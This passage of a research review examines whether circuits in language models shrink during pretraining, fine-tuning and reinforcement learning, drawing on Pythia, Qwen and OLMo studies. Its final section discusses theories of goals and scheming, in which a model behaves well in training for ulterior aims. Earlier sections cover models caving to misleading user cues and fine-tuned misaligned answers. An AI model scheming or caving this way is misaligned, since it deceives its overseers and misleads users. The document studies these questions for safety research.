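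Circuit size was less regular. Some circuits kept roughly the same number of components while others fluctuated considerably, and neither the model nor the task explained the difference. The average number of components rose with model size, with correlations of 0.72 for both IOI and subject-verb agreement, 0.9 for year ranges and 0.6 for pronouns. But with only six Pythia sizes in this range, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and only the year-range result does.

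Tigges and colleagues think more heads share the same role in larger models. Larger models also tend to have more heads for a circuit search to select from. Pythia-70m has 48, while Pythia-1.4b has 384.

### Before the model can do the task

We can learn very little from a circuit found in a checkpoint that can't yet do the task. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) found that during the first 512 of 143,000 training steps, Pythia models preferred a singular verb whatever the subject. Changing "key" to "keys" therefore barely affected the score, leaving almost no difference for a circuit to reproduce.

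Faithfulness divides by the difference in task performance between the full model and the fully ablated model. Before the model learns the task, that difference is close to zero, so faithfulness values become extreme and the search might accept a handful of edges or reject almost every circuit it tries. A plot that starts at the first checkpoint can therefore show a large change in circuit size that only reflects the model learning the task.

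Li and Subramani could not easily judge whether OLMo-2-1B's circuits were necessary, because the model's accuracy on their tasks was around chance for most of pretraining. They did find that the circuits for different examples of a task shared the most components within the first 32 billion tokens and fewer after that. We would expect the opposite if training gathered each task into one fixed set of components. This doesn't show that circuits grew, though, because each example's circuit had a fixed size.

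### More edges, but a smaller share

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues compared circuits in five finished Pythia models. Their prompts contained five unrelated words, a sixth word, ten more words, and then the first five again, and the model had to produce the sixth. They pruned edges with ACDC. Multiplying the share of edges kept by the total gives the approximate size of each circuit:

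| Model | Edges in the model | Share kept | Edges kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 1,324 | 30.9% | 410 |
| Pythia-160m | 11,467 | 12.3% | 1,410 |
| Pythia-410m | 80,581 | 4.4% | 3,550 |
| Pythia-1b | 10,009 | 9.1% | 910 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 80,581 | 2.8% | 2,260 |

Between the smallest and largest models, the circuit grew about 5.5-fold, but the number of available edges grew 61-fold, so the circuit's share of those edges fell 11-fold. Whether the behavior became more localized therefore depends on whether localization is measured by the circuit's absolute size or by its share of the model.

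The count better shows how many connections someone would have to examine or disable, while the share is better for judging how much of the model they could corrupt without losing the behavior. The share depends heavily on the model's layout. Pythia-1b has more than twice as many parameters as Pythia-410m, but fewer layers and heads, and so only an eighth as many edges. Its circuit has about a quarter as many edges as Pythia-410m's but takes up twice the share. Within one training run, the total number of edges doesn't change, so the count and the share always move together.

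Pythia-410m and Pythia-1.4b have the same number of edges, so they are the fairest pair to compare. The larger model's circuit is 36% smaller on both measures. But the researchers used a looser pruning threshold for it, and it matched the full model less closely, with a KL divergence of 0.50 compared with 0.29 for the smaller model's circuit. The two thresholds were one step apart on their scale, and a single step typically changed circuit size by a factor of two to three, which is more than enough to explain the 36% difference.

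### Different circuits, one mechanism

Makou and colleagues mainly asked whether different circuits imply different mechanisms. They built the copying prompts from words in four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed set, and extracted three circuits from each set. The circuits differed, and in Pythia-1.4b those for the rarest words kept 3.2% of the edges, compared with 2.5% for the most common words.

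These differences had little effect on what the circuits did. The researchers took the edges that appeared in every condition and added those found for only one frequency band. The added edges improved accuracy on other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own band, depending on the model. The researchers also copied internal states between prompts with rare words and prompts with common words. In every model except the smallest, the output followed the copied state at least 94% of the time. To check their method, they trained small transformers to use two different rules, and the same tests detected the difference.

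Much of the variation came from the search. When the researchers extracted three circuits from Pythia-1.4b using words of similar frequency, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three, although the circuits worked equally well. Finding different edges at two checkpoints is therefore weak evidence that the mechanism changed.

A list of components can also look more complete than it is, because a few components may need many connections. In Pythia-1.4b, the edges common to all conditions did poorly alone, but accuracy rose by 85 percentage points when the researchers kept every outgoing edge of the same components.

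Changes in a circuit's wiring sometimes affect how well it performs. Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, followed circuits for new facts as models continued pretraining, and described a phase in which the circuits form and a later phase in which they improve. They took the wiring from before and after the shift between these phases and applied it to circuits from other checkpoints. By the end of training, circuits with the later wiring performed 54% better on average.

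### A circuit that did shrink

Yao and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that pretraining can concentrate a behavior. They studied subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1b and in ten versions of Pythia-410m trained from different random seeds. They ranked the MLP neurons at the subject, such as "key" in "The key to the cabinet", and counted how many were needed to pass two tests. In the first, replacing the neurons' activations with averages had to remove at least half of the model's preference for the right verb. In the second, replacing them with activations from the same sentence with "keys" had to shift the preference at least halfway toward "are".

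The table shows the count for five of the runs, by the number of tokens the model had seen:

| Run | 4 billion | 17 billion | 38 billion | 105 billion | 300 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1b | 555 | 42 | 21 | 41 | 31 |
| Pythia-410m, seed 1 | 462 | 85 | 22 | 12 | 6 |
| Pythia-410m, seed 2 | 345 | 39 | 29 | 23 | 48 |
| Pythia-410m, seed 5 | 477 | 311 | 178 | 58 | 29 |
| Pythia-410m, seed 4 | 446 | 349 | 160 | 35 | 255 |

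The models had learned agreement by 4 billion tokens. From then on, the median accuracy of the 410m models fell from 96.9% to 91.7%, while the neuron count fell by a factor of 7 to 77 in all eight runs that trained normally. In the other two, seeds 3 and 4, prediction error jumped suddenly and the neuron count rebounded at the same time. Seed 3 ended with 30 neurons, none of which were among the 12 it used at 105 billion tokens, so a compact mechanism had apparently broken down and formed again from different neurons.

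A second measure, which doesn't depend on crossing a 50% target, also suggests that circuits become more concentrated during pretraining. Yao and colleagues measured how much the top 1,024 neurons in Pythia-1b added to the effect of the attention heads. The top 16 neurons accounted for 12% of that gain in necessity at 4 billion tokens and 52% at the end of pretraining.

The rest of the model ran normally in both tests, so these counts are not the sizes of complete circuits. They also cover only the subject's position in the sentence. With a 70% target, Pythia-1b's count rose again at the end of training, probably because the model had come to rely on neurons at the position where it predicts the verb.

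Tigges and colleagues studied the same task in the same model family and found no clear trend. The choice of unit could explain much of the difference. An MLP block counts as one component whether the behavior depends on 500 of its neurons or 5, so counting blocks can't detect this kind of concentration. Both studies examined attention heads, and Yao and colleagues found no comparable decline in them. A few heads carried the information throughout, but the leading head changed in Pythia-1b and in six of the ten 410m runs.

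### Heads that join and heads that retire

Induction heads are known to form suddenly early in pretraining. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) tracked them in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. Xu counted a head if its attention to the token it should copy was at least 50 times its attention to other tokens. The count reached its final level of three to six heads within the first 6 to 25 billion tokens, then stayed flat or fell slightly over the remaining hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens.

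The result depends on the cutoff used to count induction heads. When Xu counted every head in Pythia 1B that stood out from random noise, the number rose from 20 to 33 early in training, peaked at 43, and ended at 33. A different cutoff gives only 3 induction heads for the same model.

The heads themselves also changed. The first set of heads to pass the stricter cutoff had an overlap of only about 0.3 with the final set. Some of the heads that dropped out became attention sinks, which put most of their attention on the first token regardless of the text, and disabling them no longer affected the task. Others began to detect repeated tokens, an earlier step of the same mechanism. One such head in OLMoE no longer looked like an induction head at all, so a count based on what heads attend to would miss it, but disabling it reduced accuracy by 3.1 percentage points from a baseline between 4%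 and 5%.

Attention sinks spread throughout the model during pretraining. In OLMo 1B, the share of heads with attention sinks rose from 7% to 70% between 117 and 264 billion training tokens. Xu didn't test how this affects other circuits, but it could plausibly shrink many of them at once.

Induction circuits don't clearly grow with model size either. Xu's *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) lists 3 to 6 induction heads in GPT-2 small, 11 in Pythia 410M, 3 in Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, and 4 in OLMoE. For learned concepts, *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (2026) reports that the relationship between model size, sparsity and fidelity varies by model family. The larger EuroBERT model kept a smaller set of concepts in 65% of comparisons, but that set matched the full model more closely in only 21%.

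### What this means for agents

These studies don't support a general rule that circuits shrink with more pretraining or in larger models. Whether they shrink or grow depends on the task, the unit counted and the cutoff. None of the studies followed tool calling, unwritten planning or multi-step action through pretraining, and models learn much of their tool use only afterward. Among finished Qwen3 models, the core for tool calling was about the same size in larger models as in smaller ones, and the number of planning features rose with scale.

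The agreement results also suggest how large a change must be to count as evidence. Normal runs of the same model ended with circuits of 6 to 58 neurons, and in two of them the count more than doubled after its low point. If circuit size varies as much for an agentic behavior, a twofold drop between two checkpoints of a single run could easily be chance.

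## Do fine-tuning and reinforcement learning concentrate a behavior in fewer components?

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning sometimes concentrate a behavior in fewer components, but results differ between studies. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) made circuits smaller in two studies and added attention heads in a third. Reinforcement learning made activity across the model stronger and more even in one study, returned a circuit to its original size in another, and switched heads on and off in a third. The studies measured different things, which explains much of the disagreement, and none of them trained an agent on long tasks.

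### Stronger and more even activity in mathematics

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters. Each pair consisted of a model after SFT and the same model after further training with GRPO (two pairs), PPO (one pair) or DPO (one pair).

Their graph treats each layer's attention block as one component and its MLP block as another, for a total of about 60 per model. They kept only math questions that both models in a pair answered correctly, with solutions of similar length. Then they used edge attribution patching (EAP) to estimate how much setting each edge to zero would change the model's predictions over the first part of its own solution.

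They summarized the edge scores in three ways. Intensity is the average size of a score. Entropy measures how varied the scores are. Kurtosis is high when a few scores are far larger than the rest. The table shows the results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, for the longest excerpts tested:

| Starting model | Further training | Intensity | Entropy | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
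| DeepSeek-Math | GRPO | +13% | 0.14 → 0.32 | 402 → 249 |
| Mistral | PPO | +20% | 0.17 → 0.27 | 316 → 218 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | GRPO | +15% | 0.16 → 0.26 | 766 → 560 |
| Qwen2.5 | DPO | −1% | 0.11 → 0.13 | 781 → 673 |

Two other sets of math problems gave similar results for PPO and GRPO, with some exceptions in the shortest excerpts. DPO also lowered kurtosis but had no consistent effect on intensity or entropy.

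Kurtosis is the most relevant of the three to localization. If a small share p of the edges had equal nonzero scores and the rest scored zero, kurtosis would be roughly 1/p, so the drop in DeepSeek-Math is like going from one important edge in 400 to one in 250. Intensity is less informative because it would also rise if every edge became 13% stronger and the pattern stayed the same. Entropy can be misleading. If all edges were equally important, every score would fall into the same histogram bin and entropy would be zero, although the behavior would be as spread out as possible.

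Zhang and colleagues also didn't corrupt any edges, so they didn't test whether the model works without the low-scoring ones. Their results show how attribution is distributed but not how large a faithful circuit is. Training could strengthen hundreds of minor edges without adding any of them to the smallest sufficient circuit.

They attribute the difference between methods to sampling. SFT trains a model to imitate a fixed set of solutions, while PPO and GRPO train it on solutions it samples itself, which may use routes through the network that SFT left weak. DPO uses stored pairs of answers, so it offers less variety. The team also varied the sampling temperature, which controls how varied a model's answers are, during reinforcement learning, and the results fit this explanation.

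### From 297 heads to 265 and back

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) counted attention heads directly in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with SFT, then continued training with a variant of GRPO.

To find a circuit, they learned a mask with one number m for each head:

head's output = (1 − m) · output on the original question + m · output on an altered question.

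The altered question might swap two answer choices or name a different molecule. Training adjusted the mask to make the altered question's answer more likely, with a penalty on the sum of the m values to keep the number of heads low. This selected a set of heads whose outputs can change the answer.

The set had 297 of the model's 576 heads (51.6%) in the original model, 265 (46.0%) after SFT and about 296 (51.4%) after reinforcement learning. SFT reduced the count by 11%, and reinforcement learning returned it almost to its original level.

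Rojas Nunez and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning preserves the original circuit better than SFT does. But they describe starting the reinforcement learning run from the SFT model. If that model already had the smaller circuit, reinforcement learning expanded the circuit again rather than preserving the original.

The overlap figures also need to be compared with chance. The SFT circuit contained 52% of the original circuit's heads, and the circuit after reinforcement learning contained 68%. Random sets of the same sizes would contain 46% and 51%. The SFT circuit's overlap with the original is therefore only slightly above chance, while the later circuit's is clearly above it. Running the mask search twice on the original model would show how much of the difference between circuits is search noise.

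SFT also produced a cluster of heads that were both highly necessary and highly sufficient on their own. After reinforcement learning, importance was spread more evenly across heads, much as in the original model. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that online reinforcement learning evens out attribution.

All three circuits had a faithfulness slightly above 1. This score is the circuit's performance divided by the full model's, and unlike the usual formula, it doesn't subtract the performance of a corrupted model. A circuit could therefore score well above zero without recovering any of the behavior if the corrupted model still answered some questions correctly.

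The graph also leaves out MLP blocks, which could hide a large change, because the clearest concentration during pretraining was among MLP neurons. Circuits of 265 and 297 heads each contain about half of the model's heads, so the behavior is barely localized in either case.

### Heads that stay and heads that come and go

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, found that SFT had almost the opposite effect. They used EAP-IG to compare circuits before and after training on mathematical reasoning, and called a head emergent if it appeared only in the trained model's circuit.

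The researchers first examined distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's answers. About two-thirds of the heads in the original circuit remained, and many new ones were added. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on written solutions with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and extracted a circuit every 100 steps. Many heads emerged, about half of them within the first 100 steps, and most remained at the end.

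In the same model, fewer heads emerged with GRPO than with SFT, and they entered and left the circuit as the reward rose and fell. The final set was small and overlapped little with the one from SFT. But when Park and colleagues applied GRPO to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, many more heads became active after step 500. They hypothesize that Llama started with weaker mathematical skills and had to learn more.

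To test whether the emergent heads mattered, the team set 5 to 10 of them to zero in two distilled models. For comparison, they did the same with heads found only in the original model's circuit and with heads from a circuit for trivia questions. The table shows accuracy on two math competitions, the AIME and the easier AMC:

| Heads set to zero | 1.5B model, AIME 2024 | 1.5B model, AMC | 7B model, AIME 2024 | 7B model, AMC |
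|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 66.2% | 40.0% | 81.9% |
| Emergent heads | 26.6% | 59.0% | 53.3% | 78.3% |
| Original circuit's heads | 30.0% | 53.0% | 53.3% | 83.1% |
| Trivia heads | 0% | 0% | 50.0% | 79.5% |

In the smaller model, removing the emergent heads lowered both scores, but removing heads from the original circuit lowered the AMC score more. In the larger model, removing any of the three groups raised the AIME score. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the drop from 30.0% to 26.6% is one problem and the rise from 40.0% to 53.3% is four. Differences of this size could be due to chance when a model samples its answers.

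Removing about ten of the heads that emerged during SFT had a much larger effect and often reduced scores to nearly zero. The heads were clearly necessary in that model. However, removing the trivia heads also reduced the distilled 1.5B model's scores to zero, so such a drop doesn't show that the heads are specific to mathematical reasoning.

The same heads can also help on one test and hurt on another. The team took heads that had emerged after 100 steps of GRPO and halved their outputs in the original model. Accuracy fell from 13.3% to 3.3% on the AIME but rose from 56% to 63% on MATH, a broader set of competition problems, and from 38.5% to 42.1% on the AMC.

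### A side comparison on short answers

Senthil Kumar compared circuit condensation, which trains a model to need fewer edges for a chosen behavior, with ordinary post-training. After SFT on the four short-answer tasks, a standard search found circuits about half the size of those in the original models. The circuits were smaller in 24 of the 32 combinations of model and task. This is the most direct evidence that SFT can shrink a circuit, because the search tested whether the remaining edges were enough to do the task.

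Senthil Kumar also calculated the participation ratio, roughly the number of edges that share the attribution, before and after four kinds of training. A change below 1 means that attribution became more concentrated:

| Training | Combinations tested | Participation ratio, after ÷ before | Task accuracy | Perplexity on general text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 32 | 0.76 | 0.99 → 1.00 | 1.37 times as high |
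| DPO | 16 | 0.51 | 0.89 → 1.00 | 12.9 times as high |
| GRPO | 10 | 0.72 | 0.76 → 0.82 | unchanged |
| REINFORCE | 10 | 1.88 | 0.76 → 0.49 | 6,336 times as high |

The GRPO result seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, but Senthil Kumar warns that these runs are not a matched test of reinforcement learning. In 16 of the 20 runs with GRPO or REINFORCE (an older and simpler algorithm), the models' sampled answers almost never earned a reward, and the average reward was 0.008 out of 1. In the other four runs, the answers almost always earned a reward.

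GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that all earn the same reward, because each answer's advantage is then zero. If every answer had a 0.8% chance of being correct, only about 6% of groups of eight would contain a correct one. The reward also required an exact match in generated text, whereas the accuracy score only checked whether the right answer ranked above a few alternatives.

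The DPO and REINFORCE models also became far worse at predicting ordinary text. The changes in their participation ratios may therefore reflect damage to the models rather than a reorganized skill.

As a control, Senthil Kumar trained adapters to reproduce the original model's outputs with every edge open. The participation ratio afterward was 0.99 times its earlier value, so additional training alone doesn't concentrate attribution.

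### Why the results disagree

Park and colleagues report that supervised fine-tuning adds attention heads to a circuit, while Rojas Nunez and colleagues report that it removes them. Both can be true because Park's team counted new heads and Rojas Nunez's team counted all the heads in the circuit. For example, if training keeps 40 of a circuit's 60 heads and adds 15, the circuit shrinks to 55 heads.

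The way researchers select a circuit can also fix its size in advance. Park and colleagues kept a set number of top-ranked edges and looked at which heads those edges touched. A larger number of heads shows that the top edges are spread more widely, but not that the model needs more edges. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) kept the top 5% of edges before and after fine-tuning. It found that new components appeared mostly in the middle and later layers and that the early layers changed little. Because the number of edges is fixed, this method can show where a circuit changed but not whether it grew or shrank.

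The measured effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model it starts from. In the studies by Zhang and colleagues and by Rojas Nunez and colleagues, reinforcement learning came after SFT. If SFT concentrates a behavior in fewer components, reinforcement learning may appear to spread the behavior out when it is only partly reversing that concentration. Park and colleagues applied GRPO without first running SFT themselves, so their results don't have this problem.

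Solving a math problem also takes more tokens and more kinds of steps than choosing the right name in a sentence, which takes one token. It involves reading the problem, choosing a method, calculating and checking, so the circuit for it may combine several mechanisms and grow as training adds new ones.

Writing style can also change the number of active heads. Qwen3-8B either reasons step by step before answering or answers directly, depending on the prompt. Park and colleagues found that many more heads were active when it answered directly, although the weights were the same. Setting 5 to 10 of the extra heads to zero raised accuracy on four of five benchmarks, including from 30.0% to 36.6% on AIME 2024, but lowered it from 67.4% to 61.4% on the AMC. The unmodified model did better when it could make many attempts at each AIME problem, so the extra heads may help it find a wider range of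 solutions.

Training usually changes how a model writes, which complicates before-and-after comparisons. Zhang and colleagues scored each model on its own solutions, and Park and colleagues built their prompt pairs from the typical openings of each model's answers. Part of the difference they found could therefore come from the text rather than the mechanism. Researchers could check this by running both checkpoints on identical text.

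A circuit found at one checkpoint may also describe the model poorly at a later one. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and Yang (2026) followed circuits through SFT and found that they kept changing. To tell whether a circuit has shrunk, researchers therefore have to search again at each checkpoint, because testing only the old components could miss a new circuit of any size.

### A sparse update is not a sparse circuit

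Reinforcement learning often leaves most of a model's weights unchanged, which can sound like evidence that it acts on a small circuit. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared released models before and after training. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights stayed the same, and the share was usually above 70%. After SFT, only 6% to 15% did. (They count DPO and similar methods as reinforcement learning.)

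But the changed weights were spread over nearly all of the model's weight matrices. In one 8-billion-parameter model, DPO changed 18.6% of the weights. Each attention head in that model has a matrix of about 524,000 weights that helps determine which tokens it attends to. If the changes were spread evenly, nearly 100,000 weights in that matrix would change. An update can therefore leave most weights unchanged and still alter every component.

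Mukherjee and colleagues also repeated the training but updated only the weights that had changed the first time. The resulting models were nearly identical to those from the first run and did at least as well on the tests. This shows that updating those weights is enough to produce the effect of training. But as they point out, a sparse update doesn't make the model sparse. The unchanged weights still take part in the behavior, and a circuit may need many of the components they belong to.

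Much of the apparent sparsity also comes from rounding. Models usually store weights in bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) estimates that a single update disappears if it is smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. For a weight of 0.5, the threshold is about 0.002, so adding 0.001 leaves the stored value at 0.5. Training software keeps a more precise copy in which such small changes can add up. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) compared the two copies during reinforcement learning and found that the sparsity appeared when the software converted the weights to bfloat16, not in the underlying update.

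Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, remeasured the share of unchanged weights with a test suited to this format and got 36% to 92% for reinforcement learning. When they raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared. Rounding doesn't fully explain the sparsity, though, because the visible changes tended to fall in the same places. In one layer of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the sets of changed weights from five training runs had an average overlap of about 0.58, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 for random sets. The runs used different data and algorithms, so the pretrained model seems to influence where reinforcement learning makes visible changes.

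### Old mechanisms under new control

Post-training may also change how strongly a model uses a mechanism without changing which components belong to it. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied what they call caving, in which a model abandons a correct answer to a multiple-choice question after a misleading cue such as "I think the answer is B."

In three models from different families, the team restored the outputs of eight attention heads to their values without the cue. This reversed 69% to 92% of the switched answers across four types of cue. Restoring random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. In Qwen-2.5-14B, the effect was spread over more heads.

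The mechanism was present before post-training. Most of the pretrained models caved when the question appeared as plain text, and copying the pretrained model's weights for these heads into the post-trained model barely changed how often the post-trained model caved.

Fine-tuning changed when the model used the heads. Pretrained Llama-3.1-8B rarely followed misleading cues when questions appeared in chat format, with markers separating the user from the assistant. After fine-tuning on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none with misleading cues, it followed such cues at least as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples. Adding one vector to the pretrained model's internal state had a similar effect.

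Reinforcement learning then increased the cues' effect in 12 of 13 tests comparing checkpoints after DPO with the reinforcement learning checkpoints that followed. In two models, the team also swapped the attention patterns of six middle layers between the two checkpoints. This moved each checkpoint's response to suggested answers 61% to 73% of the way toward the other's. In one of the models, random sets of six layers sometimes did as well, but only if they included the layer with one of the main cue-following heads. Random sets that excluded such layers had little effect.

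These experiments didn't measure the size of the smallest circuit at each stage, but they show how comparing circuit sizes across stages could mislead. Four of the six pretrained models rarely answered correctly in chat format, so they had few correct answers to abandon. As with early pretraining checkpoints, researchers searching for a circuit would find almost no behavior to explain, and the mechanism would seem to appear during post-training. The same could happen with tool calling if a pretrained model has the mechanism but hasn't learned the format for a call. To avoid this, researchers would need to test each checkpoint in a format it can use.

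Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, used another kind of transplant to test which fine-tuned behaviors the original model could already produce. As a language model reads a prompt, it stores a key vector and a value vector for each token in its KV cache, and later tokens use these vectors through attention. Loos and Eberle had a fine-tuned model read the prompt, then had the original model write an answer using the fine-tuned model's cache. They did this for 12 behaviors in three models with up to 8 billion parameters.

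The original model usually adopted response habits such as writing in German or refusing harmless requests. Broader tendencies also largely transferred. For example, after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The original model never did, but when given the fine-tuned model's cache for both the prompt and the answer so far, it did so 4.8% of the time.

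New skills, such as extracting records in a structured format and converting Georgian or Hungarian spelling into pronunciation, mostly didn't transfer. For these skills, the model needed its changed weights while writing the answer.

Much of the effect on habits and tendencies came from a few positions in the text, especially the chat markers and the last token of the prompt. This doesn't show that only a few components were involved, because the cache at each position holds keys and values from every layer. Loos and Eberle suggest that this kind of fine-tuning can act like learned steering, which activates something the original model could already do. They trained small adapters at a low learning rate. With higher rates or full fine-tuning, the models seemed to depend less on the cache.

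### Checkpoints of agents

The table lists the studies that followed circuits or specific mechanisms through post-training:

| Study | Training | Task | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | PPO or GRPO after SFT | Math solutions | Edge scores with all edges open | Stronger and more even |
| Zhang and colleagues | DPO after SFT | Math solutions | Edge scores with all edges open | Weak or inconsistent |
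| Rojas Nunez and colleagues | SFT, then reinforcement learning | Science questions | Heads selected by a learned mask | 297 → 265 → 296 |
| Park and colleagues | SFT or distillation | Math competitions | Heads new to the circuit | Many, mostly lasting |
| Park and colleagues | GRPO | Math competitions | Heads new to the circuit | Changing with reward; few in Qwen, many in Llama |
| Senthil Kumar | SFT | Short answers | Edges needed for accuracy | About half as many |
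| Senthil Kumar | DPO or GRPO | Short answers | Participation ratio | 0.51 or 0.72 times the earlier value, not a matched test |
| Gupta and colleagues | Reinforcement learning after DPO | Multiple choice with misleading cues | Effect of the cue | Usually stronger; circuit size not measured |

All of these tasks consist of a question and an answer, without tools or an environment that responds. Rojas Nunez and colleagues list tool use among the areas for future work. Recent research compares agent checkpoints, but it measures behavior instead of circuits, and it reveals two further obstacles to counting components.

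The behavior itself may become less common during training. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to solve problems with tools, using two reinforcement learning methods. Accuracy rose under both, but under one, the model increasingly answered without calling a tool. Under the other, 87% of correct attempts still involved a tool. In the first kind of run, a circuit for tool calling might seem to shrink because the model had largely stopped using tools.

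Two checkpoints also rarely face the same decision. *Reach or Solve?* (2026) points out that SFT and reinforcement learning checkpoints can start with the same task and end up with different histories. One checkpoint's circuit could therefore be smaller because that checkpoint reached an easier situation. Giving every checkpoint the same saved histories would avoid this problem, and the released Olmo 3 checkpoints would be a reasonable place to start.

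## Would a shrinking circuit show that a model has a goal?

A shrinking circuit would not by itself show that a model has a goal. The main theories of what a goal is inside a neural network don't predict how many components it should take up, and the circuit behind a habit can shrink as easily as the circuit behind a goal. Finding the same components in use across many settings would be better evidence, because a model that pursues one aim in all of them might reuse the same parts. The best signs that reinforcement learning can produce such a model come from studies of behavior, which did not count components.

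### Goal realism and goal reductionism

The two terms come from a dispute about scheming. According to the counting argument, training will probably produce a schemer, because a model with almost any long-term goal could behave well in training for ulterior reasons, while only a few specific goals would make it behave well sincerely. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) object that the same reasoning predicts that neural networks can't generalize. Far more functions fit a training set by memorizing it than by capturing its pattern, yet a network trained on 992 four-digit addition problems learned to add new numbers.

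They think the counting argument seems stronger than this parody because people assume that goals are more basic than behavior, an assumption they call goal realism. They instead favor goal reductionism, the view that a model learns many heuristics that different contexts activate, and that a "goal" is a compact description people may apply to the resulting behavior.

They give two reasons to doubt that training will produce a separate goal. First, a mechanism that could pursue any goal would be inefficient, because it would have to keep information that is useless for its current goal and couldn't take shortcuts that suit only that goal. Second, an explicit objective inside a system may not describe what the system does. In their hypothetical example, a hospital planner gets N plans from a language model and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit.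 With a huge N, they expect the planner to find plans that fool the classifier, such as constantly cleaning the operating room and never operating. The example shows that finding an objective inside a model wouldn't be enough to predict what the model will do.

### Clean and messy goals

Carlsmith, in *“Clean” vs. “messy” goal-directedness*, describes a spectrum. At the clean end, a model has a "goal slot" and a separate engine of knowledge and reasoning, so changing the contents of the slot redirects the whole engine. At the messy end, goal-directed behavior comes from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires, with no clear line between the model's goals and its capabilities. He places humans somewhere in the middle, since they can reason through an unfamiliar task but also grab a cookie because they walked past the jar.

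He illustrates the messy end with two applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants the wages to donate to animal charities, while Fred simply enjoys the work. Even if they are equally intelligent and fit, Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion interferes with his work. Bob's values and abilities are mixed together, and if a model is like Bob, changing its goal could damage its skills.

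Carlsmith expects varied environments to favor explicit reasoning about goals, and pressure to act quickly in a narrow range of environments to favor heuristics. For example, a bond trader with good instincts may beat one who reasons through every trade, but the same instincts would fail in cryptocurrency. Carlsmith also suggests that scheming may require a cleaner kind of goal than ordinary helpfulness does, because a schemer has to behave well on the basis of calculating that this serves its goal, and be ready to stop when it no longer does.

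One reply to Belrose and Pope argues, against them, that training could favor general-purpose search. The critic, who had used counting arguments before, agreed that their essay refutes a common version of the argument but defended another, in which general-purpose search is a form of compression. On this account, large networks generalize because many more settings of their weights produce a simple function than a complicated one. A single search procedure that works on many problems may be simpler than a separate heuristic for each, so training could favor it for the same reason.

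Suppose each task needs its own heuristic, which takes 50 units of a network's capacity, while a general search procedure takes 1,000 units plus 10 for each task. For 10 tasks, heuristics take 500 units and search takes 1,100. For 100 tasks, heuristics take 5,000 and search takes 2,000. Whether search with a goal slot takes less capacity than separate heuristics therefore depends on how varied the training is.

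The critic had no formal definition of search and doubted that it compresses anything in current architectures. The critic thought Belrose and Pope's conclusion about goals was probably mostly true of language models, though false of humans. One of the essay's authors replied that many claims about internal search are incoherent, and that networks may be biased against it. The compression argument therefore explains why a clean goal could form, but gives little reason to think one has formed.

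### What the theories predict about size

None of these views predicts a particular circuit size. If a model has a clean goal, many of its behaviors should rely on the same mechanism, but a faithful circuit for any one behavior has to include all the parts of that mechanism the behavior uses, and there could be many. If the compression argument is right, the circuit for a single task could grow as a general mechanism forms. In the example above, switching from heuristics to search would increase the circuit for a task from 50 units to 1,010.

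If the model has only heuristics, it should rely on different parts in different contexts. But a heuristic can be small or large, so this view doesn't predict the circuit's size either.

Reductionism as a view about what goals *are* predicts even less about circuits. Belrose and Pope argue that a goal can't change without a change in behavior in some possible situation. Two models that act alike in every situation would therefore have the same goals, whatever their circuits look like. Senthil Kumar's condensed models come fairly close to this case, because their circuits shrank while their answers barely changed, so a reductionist would have little reason to credit them with a new goal. A realist would have little reason to either, because the training only removed edges.

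Some simple habits have small circuits, such as closing quotations and brackets in Gao and colleagues' sparse models. In its "behavioral selection model", Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, uses the word "motivation" even for a tendency to write a closing bracket after an opening one. But it uses the word only to help predict what a model does, without claiming that the model contains a mechanism resembling a motivation.

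Goal-directed behavior can also use much of a network. In the Sokoban network, the plan takes up 59 of 96 channels. Or suppose one component in a language model represents an aim and 2,000 others use it to select tools, arguments and words. The circuit would have 2,001 components even though only one represents the aim. Conversely, the single direction that controls tool calls in Qwen3-8B can start or stop a call without representing what the call is for.

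### Sharing is a different measurement

Suppose an agent performs three tasks, each using 40 components that the other two don't, for a total of 120. Later in training, each task uses 60 components, of which 50 are shared by all three tasks and 10 are used by that task alone, so the total is 80. The circuit for each task has grown by half, but the mechanism as a whole has become much more unified.

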